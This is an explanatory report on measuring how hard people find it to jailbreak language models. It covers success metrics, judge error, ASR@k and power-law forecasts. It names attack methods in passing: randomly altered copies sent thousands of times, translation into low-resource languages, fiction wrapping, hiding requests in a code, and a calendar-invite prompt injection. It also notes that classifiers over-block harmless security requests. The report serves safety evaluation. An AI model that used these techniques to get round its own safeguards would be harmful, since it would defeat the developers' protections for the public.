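# Measuring how much effort it takes people to jailbreak a language model

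## Why measure how hard a model is to jailbreak

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Companies that offer these models to the public, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, set rules on what a model may help with. For example, it should not explain how to make a chemical weapon or write software for breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. Many jailbreaks work on some requests but not others. A universal jailbreak works, with little change, on nearly all requests in a forbidden category, so anyone who has one can use the model almost as if it had no rules for that category.

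In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by planting instructions in material that the model will read. Davies (2025) gives an example in *Safeguards in 2025+*, a talk by the head of the safeguards team at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). A user asks an assistant to check a calendar, and the text of an invitation from a stranger makes the assistant search the user's account for security codes and forward them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with the same methods. It distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the attacker overrides the developer's wishes, from prompt injections, in which the attacker overrides the user's.

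### The safeguards and the people who attack them

A publicly available model usually has several safeguards. The developer trains it to refuse certain requests and adds classifiers, separate AI systems that check each user message, and each reply before the user sees it, and block any that look dangerous. Companies also review conversations afterwards and ban accounts that look malicious. A ban comes too late to stop the message that prompted it, but it makes the next attempt harder. Some companies pay outsiders to report jailbreaks so that they can fix the flaws before many people learn of them.

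These layers can also block harmless requests. Anthropic set a wide "safety margin" around computer-security requests for Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models, so its classifiers stop a large share of low-risk requests, some of them entirely harmless. A developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak by having it refuse everything. Short of that, safeguards only make a model more or less resistant, so a company needs to measure how much resistance its safeguards add.

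Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on more than 30 systems, points out that basic techniques cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, that the user can switch off any classifier, and that the developer cannot patch copies it no longer hosts. Most work on how much effort jailbreaking takes therefore concerns models that a company runs on its own servers.

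Some attackers are hobbyists, some are researchers seeking bounties, and some are red teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Others mean harm. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, cites lone actors who used models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups who used them in combat and daily operations, and states that used them for cyberattacks. Someone who fails to jailbreak one model can try another, so differences between models matter to defenders as well as the average difficulty.

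These people differ in more than one kind of skill. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks separates expertise in the dangerous subject from expertise in using language models. A trained chemist may not know how to get around a refusal, and a skilled jailbreaker may not be able to tell whether the chemistry in the model's answer is correct.

### Average case, worst case and the ground between

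Robustness, a system's ability to keep working on difficult inputs, has two standard meanings. Average-case robustness is performance on typical inputs drawn from some population, while worst-case robustness is performance on the most damaging input any attacker could find.

Current models look very good at refusing plain harmful requests but very weak against worst-case attacks. When Timm and colleagues put their chemistry and explosives requests to the models with no jailbreak, every model refused almost every one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) attacked published defences with full access to the models' internals, and most of the defences that involve no randomness ended up with robustness near zero. The paper adds that this does not make those defences useless in practice, and the same caution applies to any worst-case number.

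A person with limited time and skill falls somewhere between the average case and the worst case. Suppose one rewording in 10,000 gets a forbidden request past the safeguards. Average-case robustness is then 99.99 per cent, and worst-case robustness is zero because a working rewording exists. Someone who tries 200 random rewordings in an evening has about a 2 per cent chance of success, and would need about 7,000 for an even chance. Real attackers read the refusals and change their approach, so their odds could be far better. Their chance of success depends on how long they keep trying and how well they choose their rewordings, and neither standard measure accounts for either.

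Computer scientists still have good reasons to like worst-case analysis. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) explains that a guarantee covering every input spares users from having to know which inputs matter to them, and that good guarantees of this kind exist for many basic problems, such as sorting a list. Such guarantees are scarce for language models. The 2025 worst-case study could derive a guaranteed minimum only for one family of defences, which add randomness to the input.

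Researchers on image recognition met the same gap earlier. There an attacker alters a picture slightly, often by an amount nobody would notice, so that the program mislabels it; the alteration is a perturbation. In 2021 Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, put both extremes on one scale. Draw a perturbation δ at random from a fixed distribution, write ℓ(δ) for the program's error on the altered picture, and compute

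(E[ℓ(δ)^q])^(1/q)

where E is the average over perturbations. With q = 1 this is the ordinary average. As q grows, large errors weigh more and more, and in the limit the single largest error settles the figure. In the example above, give the one successful rewording in 10,000 an error of 1 and all the others 0. Then q = 1 yields 0.0001, q = 4 yields 0.1, and the limit yields 1. Rice and colleagues thought it very likely that what people want from a robust system lies somewhere in that middle range. They also found a trade-off between training methods, so a comparison at one end of the scale could miss how the same programs fared elsewhere on it.

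In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) used a setting that is easier to interpret, a tolerance ρ. An input counts as a failure only if more than a share ρ of its perturbations fool the program. With ρ at 1 per cent, the program must withstand at least 99 per cent of them. Worst-case training is known to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, and their premise was that a few rare perturbations cause most of that loss. Under the 99 per cent criterion, their method beat every alternative they tried by six percentage points on a standard collection of small photographs.

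This work supplies the idea of a graded scale, but its methods don't transfer directly, because both fix the distribution of perturbations in advance, while a human attacker chooses each attempt based on the last one. Measuring resistance to people requires replacing the fixed distribution with actual attackers, or a good imitation of them, and the tolerance with a budget of attempts, hours or money.

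### Three candidate measures

Researchers measure how hard a model is to jailbreak in three main ways. The first is to list goals, each a specific forbidden result, allow the same number of attempts at each, and report the share that attackers reach at least once. The second is the time to the first jailbreak, meaning the attempts or hours that attackers spend before their first success, adjusted for those who gave up without one. The third is the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, usually measured in hours of work by a skilled attacker.

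All three try to fix a fault in the most common measure in the literature, the plain attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of forbidden requests tried. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that this rate counts an attack that succeeds on its first query the same as one that uses its whole budget to succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends plotting success against the number of repeated requests instead, because a model with a low risk per attempt can still be jailbroken by someone who keeps asking.

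The choice between the three can change the conclusion about a model. Timm and colleagues ran 1,500 prepared combinations of known techniques and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, meaning one that worked on more than 75 per cent of the goals in at least one dangerous domain. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker, a model that writes and refines attacks without a person, against three Claude models, including Fable 5. It concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained pressure. The two findings are compatible because Timm and colleagues looked for methods that open a whole domain and left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, while the other study counted individual successes by an attacker that did adapt.

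### Can anyone break it, or how long does it take?

A deeper disagreement is whether effort is worth measuring at all. Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, say they aim to find out whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break. They give the attacker a large amount of computing power and let the attack adapt to the defence.

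An old principle in security is to test a defence against an adversary who knows the system and has ample resources, because a weak attacker makes the defence look stronger than it is. In image recognition, variants of known attacks repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues did the same to 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They argue that testing can never prove a defence robust, and that the most a tester can do is try very hard to break it and fail.

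Nasr and colleagues accept that difficulty can protect a system. Good encryption is safe because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has. But they object to calling a defence secure when a cluster of rented processors can beat it in a day. So the dispute is partly about how hard a defence must be to break before it counts as secure, and they think a few days' work is far too little.

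AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they have examined, so asking whether a model can be jailbroken does not help anyone choose between two models or tell whether a new safeguard helped. The time taken does vary, from minutes for one system to hours for another released six months later, and AISI reports it. Buyers also can't judge a model's resistance to jailbreaks from how capable it is. When AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, it found almost no relation (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

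AISI also sees value in delay itself. Building a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year, so a dangerous ability that exists today only in a few well-guarded systems will eventually appear in unguarded ones. Strong safeguards on the leading systems cannot prevent that, but they delay the point at which the ability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls the time before then an "adaptation buffer", when defenders can use the same ability and governments can prepare. Davies similarly argues that preventing jailbreaks forever is probably too hard, and that finding and patching them quickly looks more achievable.

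An estimate of jailbreak effort can also inform the decision to release a model. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes how a developer might use one to argue that a model is safe enough. Red-teamers estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards, and the developer puts that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how far the effort would deter real attackers and how much risk remains. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds that new methods of evasion will appear after release, so the developer needs to keep gathering evidence, for example through a bounty programme, and act when the estimated risk rises too far. Knowing only that someone broke the model would not be enough for this calculation, because the finding would be the same for every model.

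Governments face the problem too. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an alleged narrow jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in 2026. When Anthropic restored the model, it published the draft severity scale mentioned above. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to the attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. A pass-or-fail test would put a laborious trick that works on one task in the same class as an easy one that works on everything.

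Nasr and colleagues' standard is the right one for judging a researcher's claim to have solved jailbreaking. It isn't enough that nobody broke the model in an afternoon. For a product already in use, it is more useful for a company or regulator to know how many people could break it and how soon. Nasr and colleagues partly concede this when they write that classifiers, which they also defeated, still have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. But their warning about weak testers also applies to the hours AISI reports. A team that misses an easy jailbreak will report a long time, which makes the model look harder to jailbreak than it is.

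### Cost to break

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a computer system's security by its cost to break, which he defined as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He took the idea from cryptography, where analysts estimate the cost of an attack using the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. A defender who knows this cost can calculate, as an attacker would, whether an attack is worthwhile. A lock that costs 1,000 dollars to break is good enough for 100 dollars' worth of goods, provided the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That condition matters a great deal for language models, because a universal jailbreak lets an attacker spread the cost of finding it over many requests.

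Schechter, who wrote that "omnipotent adversaries don't break into systems, people do," also explained how to measure the cost of breaking a product. If a company offers a reward for a working attack on a competitor's product and someone sells it one, breaking that product costs at most the sale price. For its own product, the company can offer a reward for every flaw and repair each one as it is reported. Once the reports stop, it can claim that breaking the product costs at least the reward. It can avoid overpaying by starting with a low reward and raising it gradually.

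In 2007 Lie and Satyanarayanan, in *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, turned this into a proposal for certification. A trusted body would invite the public to attack a product, with a fixed scenario, period and reward, and certify the product if it survived. They argued that a measure of security makes sense only if it accounts for the attacker's knowledge, persistence and tools, and that certificates should expire because attack methods improve. They also addressed objections from the security experts Schneier and Spafford, who had called such contests unfair because vendors set arbitrary rules, and had doubted that the prizes were large enough to attract skilled people. Finally, they thought it intuitively false that a product that survives ten months is ten times as secure as one that survives one month.

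Half of Schechter's method carries over easily to language models, since a jailbreak found for a known price sets an upper limit on the cost of breaking a model. A lower limit is harder to set because it depends on people no longer reporting new jailbreaks, and AISI's record gives little reason to expect that. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search through their toolkit at about 58 dollars for Grok 4.5 and 278 dollars for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that costs varied more than a hundredfold across the leading models. For models they failed to break, they give a statistical minimum, which holds only for an attacker who works as they did. When an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations instead, 231 were universal jailbreaks for Gemini, compared with 18 from twice as many random tries. Schechter defines the measure as the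 lowest cost to anyone, which a random search is unlikely to have found.

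## Deciding what counts as a success and what counts as effort

Any measurement of the effort needed to jailbreak a model depends on what the testers count as a success and what they count as effort. Before the first attempt, they have to choose the goals, the judge (the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt worked), what the attackers can see and change, and the unit of effort. Teams that choose differently can publish very different numbers for the same model.

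Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken many comparisons of attack success rates to a clinical trial that calls a new drug better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate. In one of their examples, a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported that its method reached 89 per cent of goals on Meta's Llama 2, against 31 per cent for an older method. The new method could use the best of 392 replies per goal, while the old one got a single reply. If each reply had only a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98 per cent of the time, so the gap is poor evidence that the new method is better.

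### The goals

Chouldechova and colleagues also read 160 supposedly harmful requests from a 2024 comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. Depending on the model, 31 to 52 per cent of these requests had succeeded without a jailbreak, and in some categories 80 per cent or more had. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one asking how subscriptions to adult websites work. Only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had complied; seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such a list mostly reflects the choice of requests rather than the strength of the jailbreak.

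The requests on a list also differ in difficulty from topic to topic, and nobody has a good way to correct for this. If the crime requests are blunt and the hate-speech requests are subtle, a model will look weaker on one topic than the other, whatever its real weaknesses are.

An easy check is to give the model every goal as a plain request before anyone attacks it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends giving this baseline as many attempts as the attack gets.

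### The judge

The crudest way to judge an attack is to check the reply against a list of refusal phrases and count it as a success if it contains none of them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared this method with a trained classifier and with a language model that scores how specific and convincing each reply is from 0 to 1, counting scores above 0.5 as successes. The study tested eight known attacks with 50 requests on three small open-weight models. Attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data succeeded on 96.0 per cent of the 150 request-model pairs under the phrase list, 62.7 per cent under the classifier and 2.7 per cent under the language model. For one of the target models, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving any help.

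An attack that wraps the request in fiction scored zero with the classifier as judge and 37.3 per cent with the language model, so the language model wasn't always the strictest of the three judges. The choice of judge can therefore determine which attack looks dangerous.

Judges can also favour one target over another. Write α for the true share of successes, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge passes, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly passes. On average the study will report

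TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attackers truly succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. Yet the measured success rates are 46 per cent for one model and 60 per cent for the other. The judge would produce the 60 per cent figure if it counted 90 per cent of the second model's real successes and 30 per cent of its failures as successes. Checking a judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough, and they recommend publishing its error rates separately for each model and each attack.

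### How judge errors grow with attempts

Most studies count a goal as broken if any attempt at it passes the judge, which gives the judge a fresh chance to make a mistake with every attempt. If it wrongly passes a share f of failures, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it credits an unbroken goal after k failed attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a judge wrongly passes 1 per cent of failed attempts and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it credits at least one false success on a goal is 1 per cent after one attempt, 39.5 per cent after 50 and about 63 per cent after 100. After 100 attempts per goal, it would report that attackers had broken most of the goals even if every attempt had failed. To keep the false credit below 5 per cent over 100 attempts, the judge could wrongly pass only about one failure in 2,000. In practice, mistakes are rarely independent. If the judge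 makes them on the same few goals every time, fewer goals get false credit, but those goals look broken however often anyone repeats the test.

Real judges seem to have error rates much higher than 1 per cent on the replies that matter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies that four open-weight models gave under five kinds of attack. Four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. This result makes the judges look worse than they are overall, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. But flagged replies are the ones that produce a best-of-many score. On one model, the attack that sends many slightly altered copies of a request (up to 10,000 per goal) looked like the strongest, but it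 became the weakest once the study multiplied its success rate by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful.

That correction is rough, since a goal with five flagged replies is more likely to have a real success among them than a goal with one. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal instead of stopping at the first. It also found that adding judges helps little, because on some goals almost all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

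Having a person check every flagged reply looks like the best remedy, and it needn't be much work. If the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of failed attempts, 100 attempts at an unbroken goal will produce about one false alarm. This check won't catch successes that the judge missed, and the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* don't measure those either.

A published error rate may not be the one the formula needs. In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 2.7 per cent, based on two annotators' reading of 120 flagged replies. This is the share of flagged replies that were actually failures, but the formula needs the share of failures that the judge wrongly passes. The share they report depends on how often the attack works, and theirs succeeded on more than 96 per cent of goals on the two models they sampled. Against a model that gives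 in once in 100 attempts, a judge that wrongly passes 1 per cent of failures would flag about as many failures as real successes.

Repeating a request may also produce real successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, none of 50 unaltered requests got past a small Llama 2 model from 2023 on a single try, according to any of the three judges. With 100 tries each, the share of requests that succeeded rose to 100 per cent under the phrase list, 80 per cent under the classifier and 50 per cent under the language model. An informal check by hand put it at about 42 per cent, but the paper describes this as one person's subjective estimate and leaves open how much of the rise was genuine. If the estimate is right, the phrase list gave more than twice the true rate.

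### Whether a success is any use

A reply can comply with a request and still be wrong. Bomb recipes are hard to grade, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. All eight jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92 per cent.

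Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but this is now a weak reason to discount them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of biology questions. More capable models lost less of their capability, and Opus 4.6 with its longest thinking time showed minimal loss under nearly every attack. Some loss remained on questions that need a lot of reasoning and in a preliminary test where the model worked through a task over many steps. The study covers only one family of models and uses harmless biology as a stand-in for dangerous biology, but it is enough evidence that developers can't simply assume jailbroken answers are bad.

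*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores harmful replies from 0 to 1 on how far someone could follow them. The judge splits each reply into steps, looks each step up on the web and checks that the steps come in a workable order. Scores above 0.25 count as successes. Wu and colleagues ran the judge on small samples of replies (49 to 77) that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected between 22.1 and 51.0 per cent of them on three benchmarks and none on the fourth. Nobody has independently settled whether the judge or the original labels were right where they disagreed. The judge wrongly passed 42.2 per cent of 154 replies in which models had given deliberately false answers, though the five other judging methods tested passed between 57 and 96 per cent.

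How strict the judge should be depends on the harm. A threatening letter is harmful as soon as the model writes it. Instructions for a weapon help someone only if they are correct, although Wu and colleagues accept that a model should refuse some requests outright, so that even a wrong answer breaks policy. A developer checking whether its rules held should count every non-refusal. To estimate how long a dangerous person would need, it should count only replies that would have helped, which usually gives a longer time. It should also account for that person's own judgment, since someone without expertise in the subject may stop at a confident wrong answer or keep trying after getting a correct one.

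### What the attacker can see and change

A programmer can adjust model settings that someone typing into a chat window may not be able to change. One is the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of settings, with 49 replies each time. The average chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to a small chance, which can be enough to produce a success in 49 tries. At the highest temperature they tested, repeating each of the 160 requests discussed above 50 times produced at least one success for 83 per cent of them. That result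 doesn't apply to people whose app fixes the temperature.

The feedback attackers get matters as much as the access they have. An attacker who sees the judge's verdict after each attempt can learn what the judge gets wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore recommends using a different judge for the final score from the one that guided the attack, though it acknowledges that the same model did both in two of its own eight attacks. Human testers can have the same advantage when a contest announces a verdict after every attempt, whereas a real attacker has to work out from the reply whether the attempt succeeded.

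Testers may also avoid obstacles that real attackers face. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because companies kept suspending accounts that submitted harmful queries. Red teamers whose accounts are exempt from suspension will record less effort than outsiders who have to keep opening new ones.

### Units of effort

Every unit leaves something out:

| Unit | What it leaves out |
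| --- | --- |
| Queries (messages to the target model) | Length of each message, the attacker's calls to its own model, the judge's calls, a person's thinking time |
| Conversation turns | Work done between turns, and whether a ten-turn conversation is one attempt or ten |
| Tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) | People's time, and differences in price between models |
| Money | Skill, unpaid time, and changes in price since the test |
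| Hours | How many people or machines worked at once, and what they had learned before the clock started |

Query counts cause the most trouble because they look exact. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report how many queries several automated attacks needed per successful jailbreak, from 7.9 for their own to 35.3 for the slowest. They count calls to the target and to any model that helps the attacker, including a small one that repairs badly formatted output, but not calls to the three models that judge each reply. Another team could reasonably count differently and rank the attacks differently. One attack in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* searches 128,000 candidates per goal (250 rounds of 512) to find the single final message it sends the target, so it can seem to need only one query. The search uses access to the model's internals that outsiders don't have with a commercial system.

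The number of tokens processed also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of turns, because a model normally processes the whole conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes about 55,000 tokens over a ten-turn conversation, compared with 10,000 for ten separate messages.

Money is the easiest common unit for people and machines:

cost = hours × hourly wage + attempts × (target tokens + attacker's own tokens + judging), each at its price

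In an example with invented prices, a person paid 100 dollars an hour makes 30 attempts in three hours, and each attempt uses 4,000 tokens at 10 dollars per million. The time costs 300 dollars and the tokens cost 1.20, so leaving out the tokens hardly changes the total. An automated attack costs the same 4 cents per attempt for the target, plus 4 cents for the attacker's own model and perhaps 2 cents for a simple judge, so 300 dollars covers 3,000 attempts. Counting only the target's tokens would miss more than half the cost of the automated attack. Judging can cost more than everything else combined. Wu and colleagues' judge makes about eight model calls and five searches per reply, which comes to roughly 200 dollars and nine hours per 1,000 replies. At 20 cents a reply, the 300 dollars would cover only about 1,070 automated attempts.

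A conversion like this makes budgets comparable, but not attempts. The person took six minutes per attempt, mostly to read the last reply and think of something better, and no fixed number of machine attempts is equivalent to that. Wages and prices also change, so testers should record the raw counts (attempts, turns, tokens by model, and working time for each person) and publish the wages and prices they used, so that others can redo the conversion.

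### One log, several success rates

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each make five attempts at each of four goals. That gives 12 attacker-goal pairs and 60 attempts, of which six succeed. The table shows how many of the five attempts succeeded for each pair.

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

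Six successes in 60 attempts is an ASR of 10 per cent per attempt. This measures the share of hostile traffic that gets through, which matters to anyone monitoring that traffic. Three of the 12 pairs, or 25 per cent, contain a success, which estimates how likely one such person is to achieve a particular goal in five attempts. Two of the four goals, or 50 per cent, had at least one success. This is the share of goals that three people can achieve if they share their results and have 15 attempts at each goal between them. Two of the three people succeeded at least once, so the success rate could also be reported as 67 per cent.

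You can't calculate one of these figures from another. If every attempt had the same 10 per cent chance, 41 per cent of pairs and 79 per cent of goals would contain a success. The real percentages for pairs and goals are lower because the successes cluster on one goal and two people.

The stopping rule also matters. Suppose Ana took two attempts to reach goal 1, and Ben took three to reach goal 1 and five to reach goal 2. If they had moved on after each first success, there would be three successes in 55 attempts, or 5.5 per cent, with the other rates unchanged. The number of attempts per success would rise from 10 to about 18. Averaging only the successful runs gives 3.3, which ignores the 45 attempts in runs that never succeeded.

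Judge error also affects some of these rates more than others. If the judge wrongly passes 1 per cent of failures, the rate per attempt rises on average from 10 per cent to about 10.9 per cent. But there is a 26 per cent chance that the judge passes at least one of the 30 failed attempts at goals 3 and 4, which would raise the rate per goal to 75 per cent or more.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found similar gaps in automated attacks, with variants of one method in place of Ana, Ben and Chloe. They tested 100 requests with each of 36 variants of an attack that hides requests in a code. On Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, the average variant succeeded on 16 per cent of requests, the best variant succeeded on 81 per cent, and 100 per cent of requests succeeded with at least one variant. On Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, the figures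 were 3, 17 and 43 per cent. They want papers to publish all three numbers, because the best variant's success rate understates what someone could achieve by trying them all.

The final success rate needs the most checking because each request gets 36 chances to pass the judge. If the judge wrongly passes 1 per cent of failed replies, about 30 per cent of the requests that never broke the model would still count as successes. Maple and colleagues relied on a single automated classifier, one of the four that did little better than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Judge error probably explains some of the rise from 17 to 43 per cent on the Llama model, but someone would have to read the flagged replies to find out how much.

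## Measuring success within a fixed number of attempts

Maple and colleagues' highest figure, the share of requests that succeeded with at least one of 36 variants, is an attack success rate within 36 attempts, or ASR@36. To calculate ASR@k, researchers take the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds for each goal, then average it over all goals. Anthropic publishes such rates for its newest models at two or three values of k. To interpret them, a reader needs to know how the rate grows between those values.

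### One goal, then several

Suppose every attempt at a goal succeeds with the same chance p, and no attempt affects another. The chance of at least one success then follows the formula given earlier for judge errors, with p in place of f:

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Here is what the formula gives for four invented goals, one of which the attacker has no chance of reaching. All figures are percentages.

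| Chance per attempt | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.0 | 65.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 63.4 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63.2 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average (ASR@k) | 2.8 | 18.9 | 43.2 | 65.8 |

At k = 1, the bottom row is the ordinary average case. As k grows, the success rate for every goal with a nonzero chance rises towards 100 per cent, and the average rises towards 75 per cent, the share of goals that this attacker can reach. Increasing k therefore moves the measure from the average case towards the worst case, roughly as q does in Rice and colleagues' scale. But it only approaches the worst case for one source of attacks. Someone with a different method might reach the fourth goal on the first try, and no value of k would reveal that.

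An ASR@500 means little without a description of the 500 attempts. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested an automated attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request. With 500 copies per request, it succeeded on 56 per cent of requests to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, which was 22 times the rate for sending the unaltered request 500 times. When they set the temperature to zero, resending the same text barely helped, because the replies hardly varied and the attempts were not independent.

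A tester doesn't have to rerun everything for each value of k. If n attempts at a goal produced c successes, the chance that k of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In the earlier example, Ana succeeded on three of her five attempts at goal 1, so her ASR@2 for that goal is 1 − 1/10, or 90 per cent. Putting her 60 per cent success rate into the simple formula gives 84 per cent, which is too low on average because it treats a noisy estimate of p as exact. The counting formula works only when k is no larger than n, so it can't forecast what a more persistent attacker would achieve.

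### Why unequal goals produce a power law

If all four goals in the table had the average chance of 2.8 per cent per attempt, ASR@100 would be 94 per cent instead of 43.2. The average is almost useless for predicting ASR over many attempts, because it comes mostly from the easy goals, and the goals still unbroken after many attempts are mostly the hard ones.

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, every extra attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by 1 − p, so that chance shrinks exponentially. In published jailbreaking data, however, the average over goals shrank far more slowly. It followed a power law, in which ten times as many attempts always divide the remaining failures by the same factor. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reexamined these data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, covering 159 harmful requests to models from 2024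 and earlier. They found that each request followed the exponential curve, and in most models only the average followed the power law.

This is because, after k attempts, an attacker has almost certainly reached the goals whose p is well above 1/k, and most of those left have a p of about 1/k or less. How fast the remainder shrinks depends on how many goals have a p close to zero. The chance of failing on a single goal falls exponentially with k, as (1 − p)^k. But if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across goals, the average of (1 − p)^k is exactly 1/(k + 1), so attackers have failed on 9.1 per cent of goals after 10 attempts and on 0.99 per cent after 100.

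Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), the average failure rate after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) once k is large. They also showed that the converse holds under mild conditions. An even spread of goals is the special case b = 1. When b is below 1, more goals have p near zero, and the failure rate falls more slowly. With b = 0.3, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to halve the number of unbroken goals.

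The attack's success rate against one model in the data, Llama 3 8B, rose faster than any power law allows. The attack had succeeded on every request within its budget, so there were no nearly immune requests to slow the rise in the average. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the distribution of p across requests and calculating the curve from it, instead of fitting a line to the curve itself. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold.

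### Forecasting large budgets from small ones

The data came from Hughes and colleagues, whose results are now history but whose formula is still in use. They sent up to 10,000 altered copies of each of the 159 requests and counted a request as broken if any reply gave relevant harmful information, with people reviewing every reply that the automated judge flagged. They found that

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

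where N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the success rate is close to 100 per cent, −log(ASR) is almost the same as the failure rate, so this is the same power law in a slightly different form.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time, complied with 41 per cent of requests within 100 attempts and 78 per cent within 10,000. Fitting the law to those two points gives a of about 3.2 and b of about 0.28, and predicts success rates of 62 per cent at 1,000 attempts and 88 per cent at 100,000. To test the law, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to only the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the success rate at 10,000 for text and at 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images, 2.5 for audio and 4.6 overall. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack reached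 a high final success rate.

Some of the irregularity arose because the program stopped working on a request once the judge flagged a success. If a person later reclassified that reply as a failure, the request counted as unbroken even though it had not had its full number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening at the end of the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this.

In January 2026 Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replaced the fitted curve with an assumption about the goals. They treat the goals' chances as draws from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and α sets how many goals lie near zero, so it takes the place of the exponent b. The formula for ASR@k is then exact:

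ASR@k = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The fraction is easier to understand as a product of k terms. After j failures at a goal, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + j). This chance falls with every failure because a goal that hasn't been achieved after many attempts is more likely to be hard, not because the attacker is getting worse.

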